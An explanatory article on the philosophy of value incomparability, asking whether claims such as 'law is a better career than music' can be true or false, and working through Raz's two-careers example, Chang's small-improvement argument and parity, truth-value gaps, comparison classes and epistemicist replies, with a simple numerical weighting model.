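# Whether value judgements can be true or false when the options compared are incomparable

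## What are truth-aptness and incomparability?

Two options are incomparable when no ranking holds between them, not even a tie. Philosophers disagree about whether any options are incomparable, and the example they argue over most comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). A person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist has to choose between the two careers. Neither seems better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives a reason why they do not seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be.

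Suppose a friend says, "Law would be the better career for you." People often argue about such claims as though one side could be right. If neither career is better and the two are not equal, the friend's sentence may be false, or it may be neither true nor false. It might also be true for reasons that nobody will ever find out. Some philosophers think that sentences like this aren't the kind that can be true or false at all.

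The answer matters for choice as well as for the theory of truth. Many philosophers believe that a person is justified in choosing one option over another only if it is at least as good. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that, on this view, someone facing two incomparable careers would have no justified choice, and that if such cases are common, people would live much of their lives without the guidance of reason.

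### Four statuses for one sentence

A sentence is truth-apt if it is of the kind that can be true or false. "Montreal is north of Pittsburgh" is truth-apt, and true. "Pittsburgh is north of Montreal" is exactly as truth-apt, and false. "Shut the door" is not truth-apt at all. Logicians call truth and falsehood the two truth values, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a warning that is useful here: "value" in "truth value" does not mean "valuable". It works like the value of x in x + 3 = 7, which is 4. (The sentences at issue here are about value in the other sense, so the two uses will keep turning up side by side.)

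A claim can be truth-apt without being true. The textbook chapter *Metaethical Theories* stresses that moral claims could all be capable of truth even if none were true. Error theorists in ethics, for example, hold that moral statements are truth-apt but all false.

If A is the law career and B is the music career, the sentence "A is better than B" could be true, false, neither true nor false, or not truth-apt.

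The judgement that law is the better career is true if law is in fact better, even if nobody can tell, so ignorance does not add a fifth status to the list. Some philosophers think that in Raz's example one career is better or the two are precisely equal, and that people who see no ranking are missing facts about the careers that may be hard or impossible to get.

The claim that law is a better career than music is false if law is not better. A false comparison is still truth-apt, and calling it false answers the friend's question. But that answer gives little information, because "law is not better than music" is true if music is better, if the careers are equally good, or if no ranking holds between them. Chang calls the missing kind of relation "positive". A positive relation, such as "better than", is a way two things do stand to each other, while "not better than" only excludes one way.

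The sentence might instead fall into a truth-value gap, which means that it is meaningful but neither true nor false. The usual model is a borderline case of a vague word. Many philosophers hold that "Herbert is bald" is neither true nor false when Herbert's hair is thin enough to make him a borderline case, and counting his hairs does not settle the question. The same sentence would be false of a man with a full head of hair, so the gap arises only in particular cases. Some philosophers think that Raz's two careers are such a case, with "better" in place of "bald".

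The last status belongs to a whole class of sentences. Non-cognitivists hold, roughly, that moral sentences have no truth conditions, and most of them now extend this to evaluative sentences in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* contrasts two ways a theatregoer can show dislike of a play. She can say "I dislike this play", which is true or false, or she can boo. On one kind of non-cognitivist view, calling something bad is much more like booing. Other non-cognitivists compare it to a command. The logician Rudolf Carnap, for example, took "Killing is evil" to mean the same as "Do not kill". Many later non-cognitivists allow that evaluative sentences can be true or false in some thin sense.

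Simple non-cognitivism does not explain what is odd about comparing law with music. If "law is better than music" is not truth-apt because it expresses an attitude, then "a successful career in law is better than a failed one" is not truth-apt either, yet nobody finds that comparison hard. A view on which the hard comparisons are false, or fall into a truth-value gap, would at least separate them from the easy ones.

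Philosophers disagree about what makes a sentence truth-apt. On a minimal view, a sentence is truth-apt if it has the grammar of a statement and speakers use it by settled rules. "Law is better than music" would easily pass that test. *Minimalism and truth aptness* (1994) argues that truth-aptness is not minimal in this way, whatever one thinks about truth.

"A and B are incomparable" is also a claim about the two careers, law and music, and it can be true or false. If it is true, then "A is better than B", "B is better than A" and "A and B are equally good" are all false. Incomparability in this sense differs from a gap, because if it is neither true nor false that law is better, nobody can truly say that law is definitely not better.

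Not everyone accepts that claims of incomparability report facts. Reiff, in *Incommensurability and moral value*, argues that people are free to believe in incommensurability or not, depending on which conception of morality they want to embrace. He takes it to be a background presupposition of a moral view, not a theory about value. Roughly, then, someone who considers money and friendship incomparable would be adopting an outlook, and someone who compares them would not be making a mistake about how they relate. Most writers on the subject assume instead that there is a fact to get right.

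### Incommensurable, incomparable, noncomparable

The vocabulary is a mess, and a reader who moves between authors without checking it will think they disagree when they do not. In the usage adopted here:

- The three standard comparisons are better than, worse than and equally good as.
- Two options are *incommensurable* when none of the three standard comparisons holds between them.
- Two options are *incomparable* when no positive comparison of any kind holds between them.
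- Two things are *noncomparable* when the standard of comparison does not apply to at least one of them.

Every incommensurable pair is also incomparable unless there is some positive comparison besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". Chang thinks there is one, which she calls parity. If she is right, two careers might be incommensurable but still comparable, because they are on a par.

Chang calls two items incomparable with respect to a covering consideration if every claim that a "positive, basic, binary value relation" holds between them is false. The covering consideration is the standard of comparison, such as creativity, or overall goodness as a career. A binary relation links exactly two items, and a basic one belongs to a set of relations that together exhaust the ways in which two items can compare. Chang doesn't limit these relations to the standard three (better, worse and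 equally good), because defining incomparability by a fixed list would prevent us from arguing that the list is incomplete. Her example is someone who recognises only better and worse, and so calls two identical bowls of ice cream incomparable in deliciousness. We could give him reasons to think that he has overlooked a relation, being equally good, but we couldn't begin that argument if "incomparable" simply meant "neither better nor worse".

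Noncomparability is a more trivial failure. The number four is not tastier than the colour blue, nor less tasty, nor equally tasty, because neither is the kind of thing that could have a taste. Chang distinguishes this from plain falsehood with a list of objects that includes lamps and buildings. A lamp *could* be tasty but isn't, so "tasty" applies to lamps in the relevant sense, and somebody could compare two lamps for taste. (The definition above follows the handbook chapter, where one unsuitable item is enough for noncomparability. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, requires only that the standard cover at least one of the two items.) Noncomparability has little bearing on choice, since nobody has to choose between rotten eggs and the number nine for their flavour. Law and music are both careers, so if a comparison of them as careers fails, it fails for a less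 trivial reason.

Here is how some of the main authors and reference works use the two troublesome words.

| | "Incommensurable" | "Incomparable" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raz | none of the three standard comparisons holds | the same |
| Chang | no common unit measures the value of both | no positive comparison holds |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, current entry | none of the three standard comparisons holds | no positive comparison holds |

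Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, also uses "incommensurable" when none of the standard three relations holds. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, *Incommensurable Values* (2007), instead ordinarily uses "incommensurable" for abstract values, such as liberty and equality, and "incomparable" for the concrete things that bear them, such as careers.

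Values are distinct from the things that bear them, whatever terms one uses. Even if happiness and the pleasure of eating were incomparable in the abstract as contributions to a good life, some instances of one could still be comparable with instances of the other. Chang's example is the happiness of achieving a worthwhile lifelong goal and the pleasure of a lukewarm cup of coffee. So the fact that one career offers security and the other creative fulfilment, which are very different goods, is not enough to show that law and music are incomparable.

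The 2007 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry words Raz's definition in two ways. It first says that two options are incommensurable if it is *false* that "either one is better than the other or they are of equal value", and later says that this must be *not true*. The two wordings are equivalent if every meaningful sentence is true or false. But if some sentences are neither, the second wording counts vague cases as incommensurable and the first does not. Raz himself distinguished vague cases from incommensurable ones. He used "indeterminacy" for cases where it is neither true nor false that one option is better or they are equal, and attributed it to a general looseness of language. The stricter wording, with "false", is the one to keep in mind.

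### Scales, and why a missing unit is not enough

Chang reserves "incommensurable" for things that lack a common unit of measurement because that was the word's original meaning. The Pythagoreans found that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side, √2, cannot be written as a ratio of whole numbers. The diagonal is still longer than the side, so the two lengths can be compared even though they are incommensurable.

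An ordinal scale only ranks items as first, second, third and so on. A cardinal scale also measures the distance between them. Chang distinguishes two kinds of cardinal scale. An interval scale, such as Fahrenheit, has meaningful differences but no meaningful zero, so boiling water is 180 degrees hotter than ice, but 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick.

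"A is better than B" requires only that the two options can be ranked. It might be true that giving one's annual bonus to Oxfam is morally better than spending it on a new car, even though no unit exists for expressing how much better. So the familiar argument that there is no truth about which career is better, because you can't put a number on a career, fails as it stands. The lack of a number rules out saying that one career is twice as good as another, but not that it is better. Raz's case must be hard because something prevents even a ranking.

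### The two careers in numbers

Suppose that only two things matter in a career, security and creative fulfilment, and give each career a score for both. Law (A) gets 9 for security and 4 for fulfilment, written (9, 4). Music (B) gets (5, 8), and the slightly improved legal career (A+) gets (9.4, 4.4).

To reach a total one has to decide how much each dimension counts. Let w be the weight on security, so that 1 − w is the weight on fulfilment. The totals are then:

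- A: 9w + 4(1 − w) = 5w + 4
- B: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w
- A+: 9.4w + 4.4(1 − w) = 5w + 4.4

Suppose also that w may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Each weight in that range is an admissible weighting, meaning an acceptable way of weighing the dimensions of a value against each other.

| Weight on security | A (law) | B (music) | A+ (improved law) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
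| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.6 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

Music scores higher than law when the weight w is below 0.5, law scores higher when w is above 0.5, and they tie at 0.5. The improved legal career scores 0.4 more than the original at every weight, but it beats music only when w is above 0.45. As in Raz's example, the improvement is real but does not put law clearly ahead of music.

The scores are simplified: they treat security and fulfilment as if each could be measured on a cardinal scale and the two could be added together, which Chang's incommensurability would rule out. Real careers also have more than two dimensions, and these need not simply add up. Someone who doubts that fulfilment comes in units can read the numbers as illustrating the structure of the case.

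The model also leaves open what the range from 0.4 to 0.6 represents. It could represent ignorance, if one weight in the range is correct but nobody has found it, in which case "law is better than music" already has a truth value. It could instead reflect vagueness in the word "better", or several weightings could all be correct, with nothing left to discover or make more precise. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases.

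## Does a comparison need a standard and a set of alternatives to be true or false?

Many philosophers think that "better than" relates two options and a standard of comparison. On this view, the full form of "Law is better than music" is "Law is better than music with respect to V", where V is the standard. The shorter sentence seems to relate only two things, as "Ann is older than Ben" does, but speakers often leave V out because it is clear from the conversation. The friend who recommended law meant that it would be better as a career, and she didn't need to say so.

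The standard in the third place, V, can determine whether a comparison is hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two careers that are incommensurable in the sense of purpose they bring to a life, although one is clearly better for financial stability. In the two-dimensional model of Raz's careers, law is ahead on security and music on fulfilment. Those two comparisons are easy, but comparing the careers becomes hard when V is overall goodness as a career.

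### Better in what respect?

Chang holds that no two things are comparable or incomparable *simpliciter*, or without qualification. Cheese is better than chalk in taste, and apples are worse than oranges at preventing scurvy. But "cheese and chalk are comparable", said with no particular respect in mind, expresses what she calls an "incomplete thought". She finds the same pattern outside evaluation, where a stick can be greater than a billiard ball in length but can't just be greater.

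In *Goodness and Advice*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1999) argues, more radically, that there is no such property as plain goodness. When people say "That's good", she argues, they always mean that the thing is good in some way, such as being a good fountain pen, good for making cheesecake or good for Alfred. St Francis was good because he was just and kind, and chocolate is good because it tastes good. If the two shared a single property of goodness, it would make sense to ask which had more of it, but nobody knows what to make of the question whether St Francis was better than chocolate. Unless the speaker or the context indicates a way of being good, "we don't even know what question was asked".

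A person who calls St Francis better than chocolate, with no respect in mind, has not yet claimed anything, so she has said nothing false. Her remark doesn't fall into a truth-value gap either, because a gap requires a complete claim that lacks a truth value. Her words could be true or false if she added a respect. Someone who calls law and music incomparable as careers, by contrast, has made a complete claim.

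Thomson's inference that pure goodness does not exist because questions about it sound odd is open to doubt. *Thomson and the Semantic Argument against Consequentialism* (2003) constructs a largely parallel argument against pure obligation, and concludes that semantics neither rules out nor guarantees pure goodness or pure obligation. If that reply is right, the three-place view survives, because pure goodness, if it exists, is one more thing that V can stand for. The oddness of ranking St Francis against chocolate would then need another explanation.

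But we can't get rid of incomparability just by choosing any standard that yields an answer. Chang points out that comparability would be trivial if two items counted as comparable whenever some standard V ranked them. Law and music can always be ranked by starting salary, but that does not settle which is the better career.

### Standards that do not apply

"The number four is tastier than the colour blue" includes a standard of comparison, tastiness, but the comparison still fails because four and blue are noncomparable. Chang calls this a formal failure and infers that they are neither comparable nor incomparable in tastiness.

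The word "presupposition" fits Chang's account, though Chang does not use it. A presupposition is something that people take for granted both in making a claim and in denying it. The standard example is "The present king of France is bald", said when France has no king. Bertrand Russell held that this sentence is false, because it implies that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied that it is neither true nor false, because the question of the king's baldness doesn't arise. In the same way, the claim that one item is tastier than another would presuppose that both could have a taste.

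"Four is tastier than blue" could be false or could lack a truth value. The natural reply is "No, it isn't, numbers have no taste", and if that denial is true, the original sentence seems to be false. Those who think it lacks a truth value can answer that "not" has two uses. In "The lamp is not tasty" it helps make an ordinary report about a lamp, but in "Four is not tastier than blue" it may reject the whole comparison, and we can reject a sentence because it is neither true nor false.

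Chang defines two items as incomparable when every positive comparison between them is false. This definition gives some support to the view that comparisons of four with blue in tastiness are neither true nor false. If they were all false, the pair would fit the definition, and noncomparability would become a kind of incomparability. The support isn't decisive, because one can also avoid this result by keeping the comparisons false and adding to the definition that the standard must apply. Either way, these comparisons differ from calling a borderline case bald, since "bald" does apply to people. They also differ from comparisons that would serve no practical function, for which the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes a truth-value gap.

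A more serious candidate for noncomparability comes from Henry Sidgwick, who thought that duty and self-interest rest on different basic principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that one could argue from such irreducible values to incommensurability. Chang thinks this argument confuses incommensurability with noncomparability. If there is no further value that both duty and self-interest contribute to, then there is no V for comparing them, and they are noncomparable. On that view, when someone asks whether it would be better overall to give a bonus to Oxfam or to buy a car, the word "overall" may not refer to any standard.

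Chang denies that real choices are ever like this. She says that once it is settled what matters in a choice, both options will bear on it. A follower of Sidgwick would reply that nothing settles what matters when duty favours one option and self-interest the other. Chang allows V to be several values joined only by "and", so she could take duty and self-interest together as the standard. The comparison would then be complete, but it might fail because the options are incomparable.

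### Comparison classes

A man of 175 centimetres is tall among jockeys but not among basketball players. Van Rooij's *Measurement, and interadjective comparisons* sets out a theory of adjectives that the linguist Ewan Klein built on facts like this. "Ann is tall" is true or false relative to a comparison class, a set of individuals that the context supplies. "Ann is taller than Ben" doesn't depend on the context in that way. It is true if Ann counts as tall and Ben does not in at least one comparison class. If any such class exists, the class containing only Ann and Ben is one.

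This works only if the classes never order two people in opposite ways. Suppose Ann counted as tall and Ben did not among their colleagues, but the reverse held among their neighbours. Each would then be taller than the other. The logician Johan van Benthem excluded such cases with a constraint called No Reversal: if x counts as tall and y doesn't in one class, there is no class in which y counts as tall and x doesn't. Both may count as tall in another class, or neither. He added two constraints on what happens when a class grows or shrinks, and showed that the three together give "taller than" the properties people expect.

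The theory could be extended from "tall" to "good". A job as a small-town lawyer may be a good career relative to what most people can get, but not relative to what a prizewinning graduate can get. "Law is a good career" could then be true in one conversation and false in another, while "law is a better career than music" stayed the same in both. Comparison classes would explain some disputes about whether a career is good, but they don't explain why neither of two careers seems better. They also don't specify the respect in which careers are compared, which isn't a problem for height because it has only one dimension. Van Rooij reports that Klein thought "cleverer than" does not seem to put everyone in order. Whether the logic of comparatives forces "better" to order everything it compares is a separate dispute.

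### Rast's better-making properties

Rast (2024), in *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement*, treats claims such as "This knife is good" as true or false relative to a value structure, which is roughly a set of rankings, one for each aspect of a value, together with a way of combining them. Comparisons of knives partly determine this structure. Rast does not think this makes truth a matter of opinion, because properties of the knives make the comparisons true.

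He calls P a better-making property, for a given value and two objects a and b, when this rule holds:

If a has P and b lacks P, then a is better than b.

If one phone runs for 24 hours on a charge and another for 8, the longer running time makes the first better in battery life. The rule also implies that if a is not better than b, then a has no better-making property for that value that b lacks. Rast accepts better-making properties because he thinks it would be absurd to call a better if nobody could cite anything in its favour that b lacked. He excludes the property of being better than b, and any other that merely restates the comparison, because allowing them would make the rule empty. He also excludes being *believed* to be better or cheaper. If Alice thinks that a is cheaper and later finds out that it isn't, she will admit that she misjudged its cost.

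Suppose one kitchen knife is sharper and the other has a better handle. If sharpness and handle quality both made a knife better by the same value, each knife would be better than the other. Rast therefore assigns them to separate sub-values and asks how these combine. If sharpness outranks the handle, the sharper knife is better. If the two count equally, the knives may be equally good, for example when one scores 5 for sharpness and 3 for its handle, the other scores 3 and 5, and the scores are simply added. The combination may also fail to yield a ranking, which is how Rast represents incomparability.

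So stating the value structure in full does not guarantee an answer about law and music. Law has a better-making property for security, and music has one for fulfilment. If these two sub-values do not combine, neither career has a better-making property for overall goodness as a career, and "law is better" is not true. Rast doesn't settle whether it is false or lacks a truth value. He describes a cognitivist as someone who takes value statements to be true or "non-true", and "non-true" covers both cases.

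It is hard to distinguish cases where aggregation fails from cases where it produces a tie. Rast would compare the theories behind the two verdicts by their coherence and explanatory power, as we do with theories in other fields. This is reasonable, but it isn't obvious which facts about being a lawyer or a clarinettist would favour one theory over the other.

### Whose standards?

Rast leaves matters of taste out of his account. He thinks that if Alice prefers chocolate ice cream and Bob prefers vanilla, they don't really disagree, and so are not comparing values in the strict sense. Relativists want to treat such cases as real disagreements. Wright (2021), in *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value*, discusses two diners, John and Sara. John calls a mushroom dish delicious, Sara denies it, and each judges correctly by their own taste. Contextualists hold that the truth conditions of John's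 remark depend on John's standards. They have trouble explaining what Sara is denying, because she can accept that the dish is delicious by John's standards.

The philosopher MacFarlane answers that John and Sara are judging the same claim, and that its truth varies with the standards of whoever assesses it. These standards are distinct from V, since two people may agree that they are comparing careers for overall goodness and still assess the claim by different standards.

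Wright doubts that relative truth is useful. If each person's taste creates a separate world of facts about what is delicious, then John and Sara no more disagree than two people who report rain in Edinburgh and dry weather in Timbuktu. MacFarlane's version has only one world, but Wright asks which state of affairs in it the word "delicious" could represent. It can't represent an ordinary fact about the dish, since all such facts together don't settle whether the dish is delicious until someone's standards are specified. It can't represent the fact that the dish is delicious by John's standards either, because that is a different claim. Wright infers that on MacFarlane's view, claims about what is delicious don't represent facts at all. He argues that anyone who accepts this already has what attracted people to relativism, and needs only an ordinary, undemanding notion of truth. He works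 out the proposal for basic taste and leaves open whether it extends to moral value.

Relativism could explain why some options seem incomparable when people disagree about them. In the model, someone who puts a weight of 0.4 on security ranks music above law, and someone who puts 0.6 on it ranks law first. Each person can rank the careers without difficulty, but an onlooker who sees them disagree might conclude that the careers can't be ranked. Raz's example, however, is about one person choosing for herself. If her standards permit every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, making truth relative to those standards still gives her no ranking.

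### Can a third option change the answer?

The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who is offered a fruit basket with one apple left. She would like the apple, but it would be rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. If her choices follow what is better, "taking an apple is better than taking nothing" is false when the basket holds one apple and true when it holds two, though the only difference is an extra apple that she doesn't take.

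She takes nothing (x) when her only other option is to take the apple (y), but she takes that apple when she could also take the other one (z). No Reversal rules out this pattern if we replace "tall" with "the thing to choose".

The usual reply is that the options were wrongly described. Taking the last apple is one act and taking one of two apples is another, and only the first is rude. The guest can then have a single ranking for both dinners: taking one of two apples first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third. On this description, no comparison changes its truth value when the basket changes, because "taking the apple" refers to a different act in each case.

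In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would rather go home if the host offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option is evidence about the host. Tea with a host who keeps cocaine in the house may also be a different option from tea with one who doesn't.

But redescription has a limit. If every change in the set of alternatives created new options, no option would appear in two sets, and No Reversal would hold whatever anyone chose. Describing the apple as the last one is legitimate because the rudeness of taking it gives the guest a reason to leave it, whether or not she has any theory of rankings.

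Larry Temkin thinks that something like menu-dependence affects the value of whole outcomes. He calls value "essentially comparative", meaning that how good an outcome is, or how two outcomes compare, need not depend only on their internal features. Handfield's *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* examines this view using three populations, here called Small, Extended and Equal. In Small, everyone is very well off. Extended contains the same people, just as well off, plus others whose lives are modest but worth living. Equal has the same people as Extended, all equally well off. Its total wellbeing is significantly higher than Extended's, but the original people are worse off than in Small.

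Temkin judges that Small is better than Equal and that Equal is better than Extended. He also judges that Extended is at least as good as Small, and suggests that in some versions it is better. In those versions the three judgements form a cycle, and "better than" is not transitive. Handfield objects that each judgement was made with a different pair of options in view. He writes the alternatives into the relation, as "x is better than y, given that the set of feasible alternatives is q":

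- Small is better than Equal, given {Small, Equal}.
- Equal is better than Extended, given {Equal, Extended}.
- Extended is better than Small, given {Small, Extended}.

No single set now contains a cycle, so betterness can still be transitive within each set. But whether a comparison between two members is true may depend on what else is available. Suppose that all three populations are possible and that Small is better than both of the others. Small is then better than Extended, although Extended was better when only those two were available. If Equal is better than both of the others, its comparison with Small is reversed, and if Extended is better than both, its comparison with Equal is reversed. A reversal is avoided only if no population is better than both of the others.

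The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposes describing the populations more finely, for example as Small-when-Equal-is-the-only-alternative. This is the same reply as the one to Sen's apple example, and Handfield finds it attractive. But he says it begs the question against Temkin, because it makes the alternatives part of each option's description, so that comparisons again depend only on what the options are like. It is also harder to say what corresponds to rudeness when the options are entire populations.

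Handfield's argument does not help those who hope to explain incommensurability away by appealing to alternatives. If outcomes had a complete and transitive ranking, we could give each one a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. That number would look very much like a degree of goodness that the outcome has by itself, and Temkin denies that outcomes have such a degree. Anyone who agrees with Temkin on this point and keeps transitivity therefore seems to have to accept that some outcomes are incommensurable. Handfield calls the argument highly suggestive, though perhaps not decisive.

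### Law and music with nothing left out

A fully specified comparison can still leave a pair unranked. Handfield illustrates this with an invented term, "more fleepish", which applies to one person over another if and only if the first is at least two inches taller. If three people are 60, 61 and 62 inches tall, the tallest is more fleepish than the shortest, but the middle one is unranked against both. The standard is exact and applies to all three, and the result doesn't depend on who is judging or who else is being compared. Improved law, law and music follow the same pattern, since improved law ranks above law but music is unranked against both.

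Many apparent cases of incomparability disappear once people say what they are asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that an act that promotes equality and an act that promotes liberty may seem incommensurable in overall value. But if the question is which does more for liberty, the second is clearly better. Comparing St Francis with chocolate raises no problem until somebody says in what respect they are to be compared. The problem with the guest's apple also disappears once she has described it as the last one.

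Law and music are still hard to compare when they are the only alternatives and the standard is overall goodness as a career for one particular person. This standard leaves open how much security counts, so it could be called incomplete. If we completed it by setting the weight at 0.6, law would be better. But how much security ought to count is part of what the person wants to know, so fixing the weight changes the question. The standard also ranks many careers without a fixed weight. For example, the improved legal career is better than the original at every admissible weighting.

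## Are the three standard comparisons sometimes all false?

The main argument for incommensurability starts from the example of the improved legal career. If two options were equally good, even a slight improvement to one would decide the choice between them. But in many hard cases, the choice is just as hard after the improvement as before.

As before, A is the law career, B the music career and A+ the improved law career, and the standard throughout is overall goodness as a career. The small-improvement argument, as Chang named it, then runs:

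1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good.
5. So A is not better than B, not worse than B and not equally as good as B.

Line 5 combines lines 1 and 4. Line 4 depends on a further principle, which Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls the Substitutability of Equality. If two items are equally good by some standard, either can replace the other in any comparison by that standard. Suppose that A and B are equally good. Replacing A with B in premise 2 then gives "A+ is better than B", which contradicts premise 3. So A and B cannot be equally good.

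### Where transitivity comes in

The substitution relies on a mixed form of transitivity: if x is better than y, and y and z are equally good, then x is better than z. This follows if "at least as good as" is transitive. Two things are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and x is better than y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. Since A+ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as B, A+ is at least as good as B. If B were also at least as good as A+, then A would be at least as good as A+, and premise 2 would be false. So A+ is better than B.

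Someone could doubt the mixed principle and accept only that betterness and equality are each transitive. The premises would still refute the claim that one of the three standard comparisons holds between every two options. If that claim were true, A and B would be equally good by premise 1, and A+ would be equal to or worse than B by premise 3. But if A+ were equal to B, it would also be equal to A, contrary to premise 2. And if B were better than A+, it would be better than A, contrary to premise 1. So some pair is incommensurable, though without the mixed principle it could be A+ and B instead of A and B.

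### From Savage to Chang

The early versions were about preference. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage used related premises to test whether a person preferred one option or was indifferent. If she hesitates between two options because she is indifferent, adding a small bonus to one should make her choose it. Savage was not trying to show that anything was incomparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published a version of the argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. As far as Chang knows, the credit belongs to Ronald de Sousa, who in 1974 described adding some justice to one of two options that a person had compared for utility. The person might then prefer neither option and yet not be indifferent.

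Derek Parfit's 1984 version concerns a literary prize. The Second Poet is a little better than the First, who is neither better nor worse than the Novelist. Parfit thought it need not follow that the Second Poet is better than the Novelist. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used the argument in a 1985 discussion of moral dilemmas, and Raz published his example of the two careers a year later.

Chang objects that some of these versions add a bonus, such as a dollar or a beach holiday, that may be irrelevant to the original comparison. If holidays have no bearing on how good a career is, then law plus a holiday is not a better career than law, and premise 2 is false. Every line of the argument must therefore use the same standard of comparison.

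Preference also differs from value, since a person may have no preference between two careers even though one is better. Only incomparability in value bears on whether "law is better than music" is true.

### Everyone in the dispute is wrong

Suppose one friend says law is the better career, another says music is, and a third says the two are equally good. If the small-improvement argument succeeds, all three claims are false, and it is true that the careers are incommensurable.

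Incommensurability of this kind does not threaten truth-aptness, since false sentences are truth-apt. The argument also relies on some value judgements being true, including the claim that the improved legal career is better than the original. The careers could still be comparable if, as Chang holds, the three standard comparisons are not the only positive ones.

### Perhaps nobody knows

People who can't say which career is better may simply not know the answer. In the model of the two careers, suppose that exactly one weight on security is correct, somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and that nobody knows which. This has the following consequences for premises 1 and 3.

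| Correct weight on security | Neither law nor music is better (premise 1) | Improved law is not better than music (premise 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | false, music is better | true |
| 0.5 | true, they tie | false |
| 0.6 | false, law is better | false |

No weight makes both premises true. Premise 1 is false except at 0.5, and at 0.5 premise 2 is false because the small improvement does make the improved option better. Yet someone who doesn't know the weight will hesitate over both comparisons, as Raz's chooser does. On this view, every hard comparison is true or false, and the difficulty is finding out which.

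Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, describes a smaller choice that makes the same point. Katie lives in Sweden and is choosing between an exciting but expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, and a cheaper beach holiday in Florida. Neither seems better for her overall. Now add 5 kronor, about 50 euro cents, to the price of the Churchill trip. Elson thinks it would be absurd to say that Florida is now better, and he points out that Katie would have judged the dearer trip in the same way if she had come across it first. (The argument works equally well with a small worsening.)

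He is surely right that 5 kronor is unlikely to matter. But someone who thinks Katie just doesn't know which holiday is better can agree, because two such different holidays would hardly ever be exactly tied. One is probably so much better that 5 kronor wouldn't change the ranking. On this view, Katie is right about the price, but she is wrong to think that neither holiday was better to begin with.

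The philosopher Donald Regan, who defends what he calls "complete comparability", objects to that first judgement. Chang, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection, reports his objection as a point about evidence. Cases that seem to fit the argument involve very different items, which are hard to compare correctly. But if a case is that hard, nobody is entitled to rule out that one item is better, and we may conclude at most that we are uncertain. Regan therefore thinks premise 1 lacks support just when the other two premises have it.

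Chang replies with the example of a philosophy department that has one post to fill and wants the more talented of two candidates, Eunice, a metaphysician, and Janice, a moral philosopher. The committee studies their written work, canvasses opinion across the country, weighs the letters of recommendation and deliberates at length. It concludes that neither is more talented than the other. Chang says that the committee is not reporting uncertainty, and that its long deliberation and the authority of the experts are positive evidence for its conclusion. Regan would have to say that the committee and the many other people who make such judgements are mistaken. Chang argues that the more common these judgements are, the less reason we have to dismiss them. She adds that if it were a conceptual truth that one of the three standard comparisons always holds, it would be odd for so many people to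 overlook it.

The committee's care makes it unlikely that the members have missed or misread an important article. It does less to show that they know how much originality should count against rigour, if there is a correct answer to that. A committee without this knowledge could read everything twice and still be unable to rank the candidates. Its members might well report that neither candidate was better, when they had established only that they couldn't identify a better one.

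Chang also gives a more abstract reply, in which God puts every pair of careers into a black box. She thinks that at least one pair would satisfy all three premises, for example because value might be lumpy or imprecise, so that small improvements do not always register. If that is possible, there could be some justification for accepting the three premises together. But Regan does not have to accept that it is possible, because complete comparability is the claim that no such pair exists.

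### The case from simplicity

Forrester (2022), in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, defends the appeal to ignorance in a different way. He starts from what he calls apparent incommensurability, which means only that neither option seems better and that they don't seem equally good. He argues that the best explanation of this appearance is epistemicism, the view that it comes entirely from our ignorance of how goods compare. He concludes that, of any two good things, either one is better or they are equally good.

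One of his two arguments is that rival views involve more structure in value than his does, and that this structure needs explaining. The career model shows what the structure could be. Suppose a legal career starts out very poor and both of its scores rise together, while music stays the same. If 0.5 is the correct weight, there is a single point at which law is as good as music, and beyond it law is better. But if every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is correct, and one career is better only if it scores higher at all of them, law stops being worse than music when its total is 0.8 below that of the original law career, and becomes better only when its total is more than 0.8 above. Between those two points the careers are incommensurable, so there are two boundaries to explain instead of one.

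This counts in Forrester's favour, but less than it may seem to, because his single turning point depends on a single correct weight. It is hard to see what could make 0.52 the right weight on security and 0.53 the wrong one. A defender of incommensurability can fairly ask whether a range with two unexplained ends is any stranger than an exact weight that nobody could discover.

Forrester's other argument is that only ignorance adequately explains certain facts about the scope of apparent incommensurability. One might support this by pointing out that people know less about how to trade off very different goods than about how to compare similar ones, so they should find it harder to rank a lawyer against a clarinettist than against another lawyer, and they do. But we would expect the same pattern if very different goods really did lack a ranking more often.

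### Sorbet and apple pie

If ignorance is the whole explanation, hard comparisons should become easy once people have all the information. Chang thinks some people already have it and still find no ranking. Suppose you are offered lemon sorbet or apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You try both, and neither tastes better. You then add whipped cream and cinnamon to the pie until it definitely tastes better than it did. It may still taste neither better nor worse to you than the sorbet. No expert could correct you, because your own judgement settles what tastes better to you, within a margin of error.

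Chang makes the same point about pain. A patient might have to choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache, guided only by their own view of which hurts more. She concludes that if the way the options relate can explain why this choice is hard, it may also explain the difficulty in cases where people suspect that ignorance is the cause.

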